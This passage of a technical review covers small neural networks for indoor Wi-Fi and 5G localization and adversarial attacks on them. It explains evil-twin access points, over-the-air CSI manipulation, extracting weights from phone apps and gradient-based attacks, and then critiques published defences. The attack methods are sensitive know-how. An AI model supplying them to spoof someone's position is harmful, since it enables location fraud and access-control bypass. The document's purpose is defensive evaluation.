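Some of CHISEL's accuracy comes from extra training data. Wang generated more fingerprints for each reference point by drawing random readings from a range based on the real ones, which reduced the uncompressed network's error from 8.80 to 6.95 m. This adds no work for the phone, and the improvement is over five times the accuracy lost to the recommended compression. On the same test, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an error of 7.85 m, so the compressed network beats this older method by only about half a metre.

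All these results are for the ordinary *UJIIndoorLoc* test fingerprints. Wang did not attack any of the compressed versions, and the thesis lists localization security among its open problems.

### The Bristol networks for wearables

Suwannaphong and colleagues set a size limit less than half the size of CHISEL's recommended version. They began with a transformer designed for localization, whose large version takes up over 10 MB, and trained smaller and smaller versions of it, along with Mamba networks. They then quantized the small networks, distilled them from the best larger ones, or did both.

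For the four homes, the networks trained on recordings of people following scripted routes through every room. The test recordings come from the same people's daily lives and contain natural noise but no attacks.

The group's main measure is the F1 score, averaged equally over all rooms. A room's F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the network's guesses of that room that are right, and recall R is the share of measurements from that room that it identifies. Accuracy gives more weight to rooms where people spend more time, so a network that rarely recognizes the stairs, where a fall is most dangerous, can have high accuracy but a much lower F1.

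The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the best networks under 32 KB. The number after each name is how many hidden units the network has, which largely determines the network's size.

| Home | Network | Uncompressed | Static quantization | Dynamic quantization | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transformer, 8 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 76.9 |
| A | Mamba, 8 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
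| B | Transformer, 8 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| B | Mamba, 8 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| C | Transformer, 8 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| C | Mamba, 8 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 80.6 |
| D | Transformer, 8 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| D | Mamba, 16 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

Quantization did little harm but saved little space. The 8-unit transformer in House A shrank from 27 KB to 25 or 26 KB. Its 2,812 parameters need only 11 KiB at 32 bits, so more than half of the file is other data, which quantization does not shrink. A 16-unit transformer shrank more, from about 64 KB to 44 KB, and its F1 scores in the four homes after static quantization were 84.4, 73.8, 83.4 and 75.7 percent. The group recommends this network for chips with 64 KB of RAM.

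The rise from 83.3 to 84.8 percent in House A after dynamic quantization is probably chance. Rounding the weights should not improve a network, and this network's accuracy fell slightly, from 97.7 to 97.3 percent. Other differences of about a point in the table may also be chance.

Distillation had larger and less predictable effects. It lowered the 8-unit transformer's score by 6.4 points in House A but raised it by 5.2 in House C. The gains were mostly in networks that had been doing poorly for their home. The 16-unit transformer's score changed by less than 1.5 points in every home. The group concludes that distillation is not worth the long training it requires. The results in the table are more mixed for networks this small, so it might be reasonable to try distillation when fitting a network to one particular home.

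The group also writes that Mamba beats the transformer when memory is limited to 32 KB. This is true in Houses B, C and D, but the transformer does better in House A. The highest F1 score the group quotes for Mamba, 83.89 percent, is the transformer's score in that house.

The university buildings in *UJIIndoorLoc* were much harder. The group divided them into 59 areas and asked the networks to name the right one:

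| Network | Form | Size (KB) | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 32 | uncompressed | 134 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Mamba, 32 | static quantization | 58 | 61.3 | 78.1 |
| Mamba, 8 | uncompressed | 44 | 62.6 | 77.6 |
| Mamba, 8 | distillation | 44 | 64.0 | 78.7 |
| Mamba, 8 | distillation and static quantization | 31 | 55.2 | 72.6 |
| Transformer, 16 | uncompressed | 115 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
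| Transformer, 16 | static quantization | 68 | 46.0 | 19.1 |

Static quantization lowered the F1 scores of the 32-unit and 8-unit Mamba networks by about 9 points, so a small full-precision network scored slightly higher than a larger quantized one and took up less space. The group picks the distilled 8-unit network, at 44 KB, as the best choice for a 64 KB chip. It reports F1 scores below 45 percent for networks under 32 KB, but this omits the distilled and quantized version, which takes up 31 KB and scores 55.2 percent.

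The transformer's last result looks wrong because its accuracy fell from 63 to 19 percent while its F1 score stayed the same. Suwannaphong and colleagues suggest that quantization reduced accuracy in the most common areas and spared the rare ones, but an evaluation error seems at least as likely. Each wrong guess also lowers the precision of the area predicted instead, so such a large drop in accuracy should have reduced the average F1 too.

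Networks for large buildings are hard to shrink partly because they need many parameters just to handle the access points and areas. Connecting 520 access points to 8 units takes 4,160 weights. The last layer, a conditional random field, scores every possible move from one area to another, which takes another 59 × 59 = 3,481 parameters for 59 areas. Together these make up about 80 percent of the 8-unit Mamba network's 9,543 parameters. The group fed in this dataset without time windows, so the scores for moving between areas may not have contributed much. Leaving out rarely detected access points would reduce the number of weights.

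Kouma and Masters wrote in 2025 that no method based on fingerprints alone had combined good accuracy with deployment on embedded devices. The Bristol results come close to contradicting this claim for identifying rooms in a small flat, but they support it for a large site, where no Bristol network that fits in 64 KB identified the right area in more than about 79 percent of tests. The Bristol group did not test any of these networks against an attacker.

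### Small designs of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use "lightweight" for networks of very different sizes. *Robust Indoor Localization via RSSI Fingerprinting Using MobileNetV2-mini++* (Barekati, Kiavarz Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a small network with one ordinary convolutional layer, three depthwise separable layers and two fully connected layers. Calculated from the layer sizes, it has about 30,500 parameters, which take up about 30 KiB at 8 bits each. One of the separable layers, with 96 input and 96 output channels, needs 10,080 weights, while an ordinary 3 × 3 layer would need 82,944.

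The network distinguishes 35 reference points on one floor of the University of Tehran, using seven Wi-Fi and Bluetooth transmitters. Barekati and colleagues compared it with small versions of two well-known image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet:

| Network | Accuracy on augmented data (%) | Accuracy on raw data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2-mini++ | 88.39 | 62.77 |
| Small AlexNet | 83.08 | 44.16 |
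| Small ResNet | 85.10 | 45.52 |

The small ResNet has about 448,000 parameters, almost 15 times as many as MobileNetV2-mini++, and it did worse on both tests. With only seven readings per fingerprint, the extra capacity doesn't seem to have helped.

The figures in the middle column are probably too high. Barekati and colleagues expanded 10,000 raw fingerprints to more than 110,000 by adding random noise of up to 3 dB, and they did this before splitting the data into training and test sets. Almost every test fingerprint must therefore have near-copies in the training set. The 62.77 percent on raw data is probably a better guide to everyday use, and the fall of 26 points may be due as much to the easy first test as to noise in the second.

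Barekati and colleagues also report a mean error of 0.7121 "units" without converting it to metres, and they leave trials on phones to future work. They use "robust" to mean resistant to noise, and they did not test attacks.

*Depthwise Separable CNN for D-MIMO Indoor Localization with Data Reduction* (Mystriotis, Martinez Alonso and colleagues, 2026) also uses depthwise separable layers. The system places up to eight radio units, with eight antennas each, around a square area. Each unit measures CSI from the signal a device sends. Sending all the raw data to a central computer would overload the connection, so a small network near each unit first reduces it to a short list of numbers. The central computer combines the lists and calculates the device's position.

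Each small network is 1.39 MB in size and uses about 2 million arithmetic operations per estimate. Mystriotis and colleagues calculate that this is roughly 500 times less computation than earlier designs need. The mean error was 5.3 mm with all eight radio units, and 8.5 mm with four units and a hundredth of the data. These errors are more than a hundred times smaller than those of any RSS system described so far, but the conditions were favourable, with densely spaced fingerprints and a clear path between the device and the antennas. Mystriotis and colleagues did not test how noise or attacks affect the networks.

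Their networks run on the radio network's own equipment, where 1.39 MB is very little. Most of the microcontrollers on the Bristol list could not store even one of these networks at 32 bits, though an 8-bit version would need only about 350 KB.

A network that uses CSI can be smaller than that. Wang's thesis also presents CSILoc, which slides its filters along the list of subcarriers instead of across an image. According to Mystriotis and colleagues, it has between 11,280 and 12,600 parameters and runs in 1.89 milliseconds on a phone. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take up about 12 KiB. Wang collected the data in a university building during working days, so it includes disturbance from people and electronic equipment, though no deliberate interference.

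In *Masked Latent Prediction of CSI for Indoor Localization*, Labriji, Maleki and Koteshwar Srinath (2026) use "lightweight" only for the small network that turns a transformer's output into coordinates. The transformer first learns from unlabelled CSI by predicting hidden measurements from visible ones, then stays fixed while the small network is trained. In a test on measured signals with half of each series hidden, the mean error was 0.42 m, compared with 0.90 m for a convolutional network.

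Retraining only the small network on top for a new building saves labelled data and time, but the device or server still has to run the transformer. A standard transformer with the same eight layers and width of 256 has about 6.3 million parameters, which take up 6 MiB at 8 bits, too much for a wearable to hold. The system also averages its answers over six different choices of hidden measurements, so each estimate takes six passes.

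## Attacks on localization networks and the errors they cause

An attacker can interfere with a fingerprint at the transmitter, in the air, or on the device that measures it. Most published experiments edit stored fingerprints instead of transmitting radio signals. This allows changes that a real transmitter could not make, so the resulting errors may not match what an attacker could cause over the air.

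### What an attacker can physically do

Wi-Fi routers broadcast short messages called beacons several times a second, which contain the network's name and the router's hardware address. A phone measures each beacon's signal strength and records it under that address. A rogue access point that copies the name and address can therefore supply the reading for the real router. This attack is called an evil twin. As Gufran and colleagues describe it, the rogue access point also blocks the real router, so only the false signal reaches the phone.

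The attacker needs a transmitter within range of the phone. The attacker controls the transmitter's power but not the phone's reading, which also depends on distance and walls. In open space, doubling the distance lowers the signal by 6 dB. A transmitter tuned to mislead a phone in one spot will produce a different reading a few metres away.

Gufran and colleagues also describe a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker intercepts signals between the router and the phone and alters them before passing them on. They base it on ARP spoofing, which tricks devices on a network into sending their data to the wrong machine. But ARP spoofing doesn't change how strongly the phone receives the router's beacons, so the attacker would still have to transmit or block radio signals to change that.

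Some attacks need no network access. *Sec5GLoc* lists metal sheets and reflectors, which can remove or add a signal path and are easy to mistake for an ordinary change in the room. It also cites an earlier attack that used a directional antenna made from a tin can.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization With Channel State Information Tensors*, consider the device the easiest target. Routers tend to be well secured, and a signal sent through the air changes on the way, but phishing or malware can reach a personal phone, where the attacker can set every reading exactly. However, malware with that much control could often report a false position directly, without misleading the network. Attacking the network through the phone makes most sense when malware can alter the Wi-Fi scan but not the app that uses it.

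Editing a stored fingerprint is equivalent to this last kind of attack. An attacker working over the air doesn't know the exact fingerprint the phone is about to measure, can't lower a reading without weakening or silencing the real router, and may be unable to change one reading without affecting others.

### Three ways to calculate an attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all the readings in a single step:

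x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇L(x, y) )

Here x is the fingerprint, y the true position and L the network's training error. The gradient ∇L contains one slope per reading, and the sign function keeps only its direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is zero). Every reading therefore moves by the full limit ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The table applies this to the invented fingerprint from the first section, with invented slopes and ε = 0.1:

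| Access point | Original (dBm) | Slope | Attacked, scaled | Attacked (dBm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -45 | 0.8 | 0.65 | -35 |
| B | -62 | -0.3 | 0.28 | -72 |
| C | -78 | 0.05 | 0.32 | -68 |
| D | -90 | -0.6 | 0.00 | -100 (not heard) |
| E | -100 (not heard) | 0.2 | 0.10 | -90 |

To do this over the air, the attacker would have to strengthen two signals, weaken one, silence another and create a fifth, all at once.

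The slopes are exact only at the original fingerprint, and they change as the readings move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the slopes after each one:

x₀ = x, then xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

Clipping moves any reading changed by more than ε back to the limit. PGD usually causes larger errors than FGSM, but it can get stuck at a point where every small step reduces the error, even though a larger change would increase it.

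The momentum iterative method (MIM) addresses this by keeping a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁, then xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign( gₜ₊₁ ) )

The total g starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. The double bars stand for the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Momentum can carry the attack past a point where PGD would stop.

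Localization papers do not all use these definitions. The PGD formula that Wang and colleagues give divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, so the readings with the steepest slopes move most. This is the usual form when ε limits the total change (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the change to each reading. A total change of 0.1 spread evenly over 203 readings moves each by only 0.007, far less than the 0.1 that a limit on each reading would allow.

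Gufran and colleagues depart further from the standard. In their printed PGD formula, the gradient always comes from the original fingerprint, and clipping applies to each step instead of the total. Taken literally, the formula would allow ten steps to move a reading by 10ε. Their MIM formula multiplies the previous fingerprint by the momentum factor instead of accumulating gradients. With a factor of 0.9, this alone would lower a scaled reading of 0.55 by 5.5 dB, whether or not that increased the error. Their code may follow the standard more closely. Even so, results "under PGD" in different localization papers are not directly comparable.

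### What ε and φ mean in a building

When the scale from 0 to 1 covers 100 dB, ε = 0.1 means 10 dB. Other scalings give other values. Shifat, Ela and Jahan (2025), in *Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points*, reserve 0 for missing signals and map the rest to the range from 0.25 to 1, so the same ε would correspond to a third more decibels:

| ε | Change on a 0–1 scale (dB) | Change on a 0.25–1 scale (dB) |
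|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 66.7 |

Gufran and colleagues test values from 0.1 to 0.5, which they call a practical range, and describe the lower values as subtle enough to escape notice. But their weakest attack changes readings by about 10 dB, twice the ordinary fluctuation of about 5 dB. Their strongest changes them by 50 dB, a factor of 100,000 in power, which a simple check on the readings might well catch.

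An attack also does more harm than random noise of the same size, because its changes all shift the output in the same direction. A network that tolerates 10 dB of ordinary noise can still fail under a 10 dB attack. Suppose a unit sums 203 readings with weights of equal size w. If every reading shifts by ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by 203 · ε · w. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by √203 · ε · w, or about 14 · ε · w.

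The second limit on the attacker is φ, the share of access points attacked. With 203 visible access points, φ = 10 percent means attacking about 20 of them. Malware on the phone can alter all the readings as easily as one, but an attacker using transmitters must imitate dozens of routers throughout the building to reach a high φ.

### Damage measured on stored fingerprints

Gufran and colleagues used FGSM to simulate rogue access points on a 55 m indoor path with 55 reference points and up to 203 visible access points. They attacked three older localization methods, none of them built to resist attack:

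| Method | Mean error under attack, relative to no attack |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 3.33 times |
| Gaussian process classifier | 3.0 times |
| Deep neural network | 5.71 times |

The test shows that simple methods are vulnerable too, but it is weak evidence that neural networks are more vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour lookup has no gradient for FGSM to use, so the attack on it must have come from another model or an approximation, which would probably make it less effective. The description of the test also gives no ε or φ.

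AdvLoc, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses CSI from one access point and a ResNet-18. Its training points were 1.8 m apart in a corridor and in a cluttered computer laboratory. In the laboratory, FGSM at ε = 1 raised the mean error at the training points from 0.47 to 2.08 m, and MIM raised it to 2.36 m. At new positions between those points, the error was already 2.28 m without an attack, and FGSM raised it only to 2.61 m. In the corridor, the error at new positions rose from 1.36 to 1.52 m on average under attack.

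These increases are small partly because the system calculates a position as the average of all the training points, weighted by the network's probability for each. Confusing two neighbouring points then causes an error of at most 1.8 m. The attacks also maximize the classification error, which does not depend on distance, so a wrong point at the far end of the room counts the same as a neighbouring one. An attack that maximized the error in metres would be a harder test.

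Two other methods did more damage. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a change that is both small and effective. Each raised the corridor error at new positions to over 2 m and cut the share of correct answers at the laboratory's training points from 90 percent to below 6.5 percent. Neither works with a fixed ε, so these figures can't be used to compare them with FGSM at equal strength.

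The choice of network also mattered. Under FGSM at ε = 1, the ResNet-18 had 65 percent accuracy at the corridor's training points. A plain network with three convolutional layers fell from 100 percent accuracy at the same points without an attack to zero at ε = 0.3.

### Attacks sent through the air

In all these experiments, the researchers altered signal data on a computer. In *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, released in January 2023, Xiao, Huang and colleagues sent the altered signals over a real radio link. They described their attack as the first of this kind on a localization network.

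In one attack scenario, an access point locates the devices that connect to it, and the attacker controls one of those devices. The attacker might, for example, want to appear inside an area where the network grants access. To measure CSI, the access point divides the training signal it receives on each subcarrier by that signal's predefined value, s, which gives the channel response h. If the attacker transmits γ · s instead of s, the access point calculates γ · h.

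The attacker can therefore multiply a subcarrier's reading but can't add an arbitrary amount to it. The factor is also the same at every antenna on the access point. With 56 subcarriers and two antennas, the network has 112 inputs, but the attacker can choose only 56 factors. An FGSM attack on the stored data would normally require a separate change to each input, which no transmission from a single antenna could produce.

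The attacker also can't see the CSI that the access point measures. Xiao and colleagues therefore used signals travelling the other way, from the access point to the attacker, which follow much the same paths through the room and so have similar CSI. To cope with noise, they looked for one set of factors that worked on all the measurements from a given spot. The factors stayed between 0.85 and 1.15, a change of less than 1.5 dB per subcarrier.

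In the first test, on stored measurements from a 12 × 18 m meeting room, the factors raised the median error of a fully connected network from 0.60 to 3.30 m and that of a convolutional network from 0.54 to 3.45 m. When the attack targeted a particular false position, the estimate fell within 0.75 m of it in 74 percent of cases for the fully connected network and 72 percent for the convolutional network.

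The researchers then transmitted altered signals in a corridor, using research radios at ten spots. Over 99 percent of attempts to push the estimate away from the true position succeeded. The estimate came within 0.3 m of a chosen false position in 66 percent of attempts against one network and 78 percent against the other. The attack therefore worked over real radio as well as on stored data, but it was designed to do so. The chosen positions were only 1.8 m away, and the attacker knew its own location and the network's weights.

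A phone that finds its own position from RSS faces a different attacker, one who controls some of the transmitters but not the phone. Gufran and colleagues recorded the RSSRogueLoc dataset for this situation. Each rogue transmitter in the dataset is an evil twin that replaced one legitimate access point. The group collected fingerprints over several weeks as the number of rogues increased from zero to five.

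RSSRogueLoc has no ε, since the amount a real twin changes a reading depends on the twin's power and position. The dataset's φ is very low, with five rogues affecting 2.5 percent of the 203 access points visible on one path, while the group's simulations go up to 100 percent. The rogues also had fixed settings that nobody had calculated to mislead a particular network. The dataset is therefore good evidence of what a few careless or generic rogues do, but little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the same five devices. The next section uses it to compare networks built for resistance.

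### Malicious access points and false 5G signals

Shifat and colleagues also simulate attacks that do not depend on the network. A malicious access point can disappear, report random values, shift its readings by a constant amount, or shift them by a random amount each time. They apply these attacks to 10 to 50 percent of the access points in a 25-month dataset from Universitat Jaume I, after narrowing its 620 access points to 40. Their localization model is a set of decision trees, not a neural network.

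When half of the access points were malicious and there was no defence, errors grew considerably under all four behaviours, though the paper plots them only as curves. A server that collects many location queries can detect most malicious access points by comparing recent readings with the original survey. This caught every access point with random values or random shifts, about 98 percent of those that disappeared and about 92 percent of those with a constant shift. It wrongly flagged fewer than 4 percent of legitimate access points.

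The detection rates apply to attackers who make no effort to hide. One of the two checks flags an access point if its readings vary too much at any reference point, but the threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30 dB. The other compares average readings and, as printed, flags an access point only if they have fallen at every reference point. An access point whose average reading rose or stayed the same at even one reference point would pass this check. A test of this defence would have to include attackers who know both rules.

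*Sec5GLoc* tests false signals against a 5G system in a warehouse of about 1,200 square metres. Eight fixed receivers, called anchors, record when and how strongly a device's signal arrives along each path. The simulated attacker targets the anchor that normally influences the position estimate most. It adds a false early arrival there, timed as if the device were 5 m closer and with half the strength of the main signal.

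The anchor's false signal raised the mean error from 0.58 to 0.81 m. Removing the anchor's signal altogether, as jamming might, raised it to 0.93 m. The false signal probably did less harm largely because the network was built to give less weight to an anchor that disagrees with the others.

The attack is also harder to carry out than to simulate. Radio waves cover 5 m in about 17 nanoseconds, and if an attacker waits to hear the device before copying its signal, the copy will always arrive after the direct signal. To be early, the attacker must know in advance what the device will send and when. The paper's threat model rules out signals that arrive much earlier than the direct path would allow. According to the paper, someone who knew the localization model could do more damage, for instance by altering several anchors in a way that still fits a possible position.

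### Access to the network's weights

FGSM, PGD and MIM all need the network's gradient, and calculating it requires the weights. Gufran and colleagues describe their simulated attacks as needing only minimal information about the system. An attacker can run an evil twin with that little information, but needs more to work out the most harmful readings for it to produce.

Wang and colleagues think attackers will rarely have such access in practice, which is plausible for a network on a server but much less so for one on a phone. An app that calculates positions on the device has to contain the network, usually as a file. Anyone who installs the app has a copy and may be able to extract the weights and calculate gradients on another computer. Encrypting the file makes this harder, but the phone must decrypt the weights to use them. Since every user normally has the same network, an attack that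 works on the extracted copy should work on the others.

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network and design attacks against that instead. Networks trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, so an attack designed for one may also work on another. Wang and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on the outputs of their 18-layer one. In the laboratory, attacks designed on the substitute raised the original network's error at new positions by at most 0.25 m, compared with 0.33 m for FGSM with the true weights. In the corridor, they had hardly any effect.

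Xiao and colleagues attacked each of their two networks using the other as a substitute. The attack became weaker, but it still harmed the fully connected network more than random factors with three times the range did. On the convolutional network, the attack and these random factors were about equally harmful.

Transfer also depends on the method. PGD follows the details of one network's gradient closely, which can make its attacks less effective on another. Momentum smooths out some of those details, so MIM is often the better choice when the weights are unknown. (A full-precision network and its quantized copy are a special case of transfer, because one comes directly from the other.)

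### What a sound test requires

A network can appear robust because the attack was poor. For example, if a network rounds its readings to 16 levels before using them, the slopes that FGSM relies on are zero almost everywhere, as with rounded weights in training. FGSM therefore leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and the measured error under attack equals the error without an attack. But the levels are only 6.7 dB apart, so a 10 dB change would always move a reading to a different level. This problem, called gradient masking, is a particular danger in tests of compressed networks because quantization introduces the same kind of rounding.

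The remedy is to adapt the attack to the defence. For the rounding network, the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient, as the straight-through estimator does in training. For a system that rejects suspicious fingerprints, the attacker should look for changes that both increase the error and pass the check.

Testing also requires several attack methods, because a network trained against one may fail against another. The AdvLoc network trained on FGSM resisted FGSM well. Networks trained on PGD and MIM gained much less protection in the laboratory, where the training did not reduce PGD's effect at new positions. A good set of tests includes at least one attack transferred from another network and one that doesn't use gradients, such as trying many changes and keeping the most damaging. If either does more damage than PGD with the true weights, the gradient is probably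 misleading.

Another sign of masking is an error that does not grow with ε. A larger ε permits every change that a smaller one does, so the worst-case error cannot fall. In the AdvLoc laboratory tests, the FGSM-trained network was 80 percent accurate at ε = 1, apparently more accurate than under some weaker attacks. FGSM had therefore stopped finding the most harmful changes. The network may have learned to recognize the pattern FGSM produces.

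With scaled RSS readings, an attacker at ε = 0.5 and φ = 100 percent can set every reading to 0.5, wherever the phone is. All fingerprints are then identical, so any network must give the same answer for all of them. On a path with 55 reference points a metre apart, the best fixed answer is the middle point, which is wrong by 13.7 m on average. The strongest attack therefore causes a mean error of at least 13.7 m on that path for any network, and a test that reports a smaller error at those settings did not use the strongest attack.

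Gufran and colleagues report that the errors of their adversarially trained networks level off at about ε = 0.2. Their figures are averages over all values of φ and five buildings, so the 13.7 m doesn't apply directly. Unless the errors were already very large by then, they more likely leveled off because the attacks reached their limit before the networks did.

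## Robust localization networks designed for small devices

Adversarial training is the most common defence for localization networks. It adds nothing to the finished network, so in principle it suits phones and wristbands. However, its effectiveness depends on how designers alter the fingerprints used in training, and some have used it with networks too large for a wearable.

### The training objective

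Ordinary training looks for weights that make the error small on the training fingerprints. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has made the worst change allowed. With θ for the weights and L for the training error, the objective is

minimize over θ the average of [ max L( f(x + δ), y ) over every change δ that stays within ε ]

where the average runs over all the training fingerprints x and their positions y. The part in brackets is the worst case from *Sec5GLoc*, with the training error in place of the error in metres.

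The adversarial training objective has an inner problem, finding the most harmful change to a fingerprint, and an outer problem, adjusting the weights so that this change does less harm. Solving the inner problem exactly takes too long for most networks, so designers approximate it with FGSM, which takes one step, or PGD, which takes several. If the approximation is poor, the network is trained against a weak attack.

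Gufran and colleagues add up the error on the original fingerprint and on its altered copy:

total = L( f(x), y ) + L( f(x + η), y )

where η is the change that the attack method produces. If the network gives the correct reference point a probability of 80 percent on the original and 30 percent on the altered copy, the total is −log 0.8 − log 0.3 = 0.22 + 1.20 = 1.42. Most of it comes from the altered copy, so training works mainly on that, while the first term keeps the network from forgetting what unaltered signals look like.

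Adversarial training requires extra computation from whoever trains the network. One training pass runs a fingerprint through the network and computes the gradient. With FGSM, the pass on the original fingerprint also provides the gradient for the attack, so each fingerprint needs two passes instead of one. PGD with ten steps needs 11. SENTINEL trains for 300 rounds, and a 64 m path has 320 training fingerprints, which makes 96,000 passes without adversarial training, 192,000 with FGSM and about 1.06 million with ten-step PGD. Even ten-step PGD is a modest job for a desktop computer. The extra computation matters more if phones do the training, or if an operator has to retrain often because access points keep disappearing.

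Training cannot remove all the error caused by an attacker who controls every reading. Even at ε = 0.1, or 10 dB, if the readings at two reference points differ by at most 20 dB for every access point, the attacker can shift both fingerprints to the same values midway between them. The network must then give the same answer for both points, so its two errors add up to at least the distance between the points.

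In open space, a difference of 20 dB means that one point is ten times as far from the access point as the other. Walls make signals weaken faster, so real places are easier to tell apart than points in open space. Even so, an error of several metres may be unavoidable under the strongest 10 dB attack on every access point. An attacker with five transmitters can do much less, because the unaltered readings still distinguish the two places.

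### AdvLoc and CALLOC

Early work on localization security did not always distinguish attacks from accidental interference. *Secure, accurate, real-time, and heterogeneity-resilient indoor localization with smartphones* treats intentional and unintentional Wi-Fi jamming and spoofing as a single source of error. Training on random examples can teach a network to cope with random interference, but the objective above requires examples chosen to do harm.

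AdvLoc, the CSI system by Wang and colleagues, was trained on such examples but was not designed for small devices. It uses a ResNet-18, which in its standard form has about 11 million parameters. These take up more than 10 MiB even at 8 bits each.

CALLOC (2023), by Gufran and Pasricha of Colorado State University, kept AdvLoc's FGSM training but used an attention network and curriculum learning, which presents easy examples first. Training starts with clean fingerprints and moves on to progressively stronger attacks, made by raising ε or attacking more access points. Starting with clean signals lets the network learn the building's layout first. If it were trained on strong attacks before then, it might learn to give vague answers that are never very wrong.

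An attention network compares one set of features with several others and gives the most similar ones the most weight. In the usual version, the weight of item j is

aⱼ = exp( q · kⱼ / √d ) / (the same expression summed over all items)

where q describes the current input, kⱼ describes the stored item, and d is the number of features in each. Suppose the scores inside the exponential are 4 for the correct place, 3 for its neighbour and 0 for a distant one. The weights are then 72, 27 and 1 percent. If an attack changes the first two scores to 3.5 and 3.4, the weights become 52, 47 and 2 percent (after rounding). The correct place is still ahead, and the competition comes from next door.

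The curriculum may have helped only slightly. In the SENTINEL tests, AdvLoc's mean error was about 8 percent higher than CALLOC's under simulated attacks and about 2 percent higher with real rogue access points. These differences can't be attributed to the curriculum alone, because the two systems use different networks and AdvLoc was designed for CSI, while the tests used RSS.

### SENTINEL's capsule network

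SENTINEL is motivated by a weakness of convolutional networks, which are good at detecting that a feature is present but can neglect where it is. A face-recognition network, for example, may accept a picture in which the eyes and mouth have swapped places. Gufran and colleagues call this the spatial invariance problem and argue that it matters for localization fingerprints, because the meaning of a strong reading depends on its position in the list.

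This problem arises in convolutional networks but not in plain fully connected ones, because those have a separate weight for every access point. SENTINEL has the problem partly because it turns the fingerprint into a greyscale image one pixel high. Its first layer slides 32 filters along that row, and each filter combines signals from access points that are next to each other on the list but may be at opposite ends of the building.

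The next layer consists of capsules. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector, which has a length and a direction. The length indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the direction can carry other information about it, such as its position. A "squash" function keeps the length below 1:

u = ( ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²) ) · ( s / ‖s‖ )

where s is the vector before squashing and ‖s‖ is its length. A vector of length 5 shrinks to 0.96, and one of length 0.2 shrinks to 0.04, so weak features almost vanish while the direction stays the same.

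SENTINEL has eight of these primary capsules, each with 32 units, and an outer layer with one 32-unit capsule per reference point. A routing procedure strengthens the connections between capsules that agree. In most capsule networks, routing repeats several times for every input, which makes the layer slower than its size suggests. On a device with an accelerator built for convolution, the squashing and routing would probably still run on the CPU.

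The last component is a "majority voting layer", meant to limit the influence of any one capsule's mistake. Its printed formula only picks the reference point with the highest probability, as almost every classifier does.

Capsule networks need many parameters because, in the usual design, each pair of a primary and an outer capsule has its own table of weights. With 32-unit capsules, each table has 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights. Eight primary capsules and 60 outer capsules, one per reference point, would need 8 × 60 × 1,024 = 491,520 weights. Networks that repeat the primary capsules at several places along the input need several times as many, which may be how SENTINEL reaches 2,117,687 parameters. Reducing the capsules to 16 units each would cut the number of these weights to a quarter.

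Gufran and colleagues gave SENTINEL fewer capsules, and fewer units per capsule, than EDGELOC, an earlier capsule network for localization. They call this pruning, although they chose a smaller design instead of removing parts from a trained network. They compare SENTINEL with EDGELOC but not with a larger version of itself, so their experiment doesn't show how the reduction affected adversarial robustness. At 8.07 MB, SENTINEL is small enough for a phone. They say it also suits most resource-constrained edge devices, but the microcontrollers considered earlier could not store it even at 8 bits per weight.

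### How much the capsules contribute

The group trained four versions of SENTINEL. One was trained only on clean fingerprints, and each of the other three was also trained on fingerprints altered by one attack (FGSM, PGD or MIM), with ε = 0.1 and every access point attacked. The table shows each network's mean error divided by that of the FGSM-trained version. The simulated attacks use values of ε up to 0.5 and target any share of access points. The last column shows results on the RSSRogueLoc data, which was recorded near real rogue transmitters.

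| Network | Adversarial training | Simulated attacks | Real rogue access points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | FGSM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SENTINEL | PGD | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| CALLOC | FGSM with curriculum | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| AdvLoc | FGSM | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| SENTINEL | MIM | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| SENTINEL | none | 2.82 | 2.27 |
| EDGELOC | none | 2.83 | 1.91 |
| CNNLOC (convolutional) | none | 3.13 | 2.34 |
| VITAL (transformer) | none | 3.50 | 2.80 |

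The low end of the paper's headline range of 1.47 to 3.5 is for another version of SENTINEL. The closest separate system is CALLOC, at 1.55, and the closest from outside Colorado State is AdvLoc, at 1.68.

Most of the improvement under simulated attack seems to come from adversarial training. Without it, SENTINEL did no better than EDGELOC, only about 10 percent better than the convolutional CNNLOC, and clearly worse than CALLOC and AdvLoc. Adding FGSM training cut SENTINEL's error by 65 percent. Capsules may still help in networks trained this way, since the FGSM-trained SENTINEL also beat the other two FGSM-trained systems, but checking this would require FGSM training for EDGELOC, CNNLOC and VITAL too. For a small device, adversarial training may be the most useful part of SENTINEL, and it adds no computation when the network runs.

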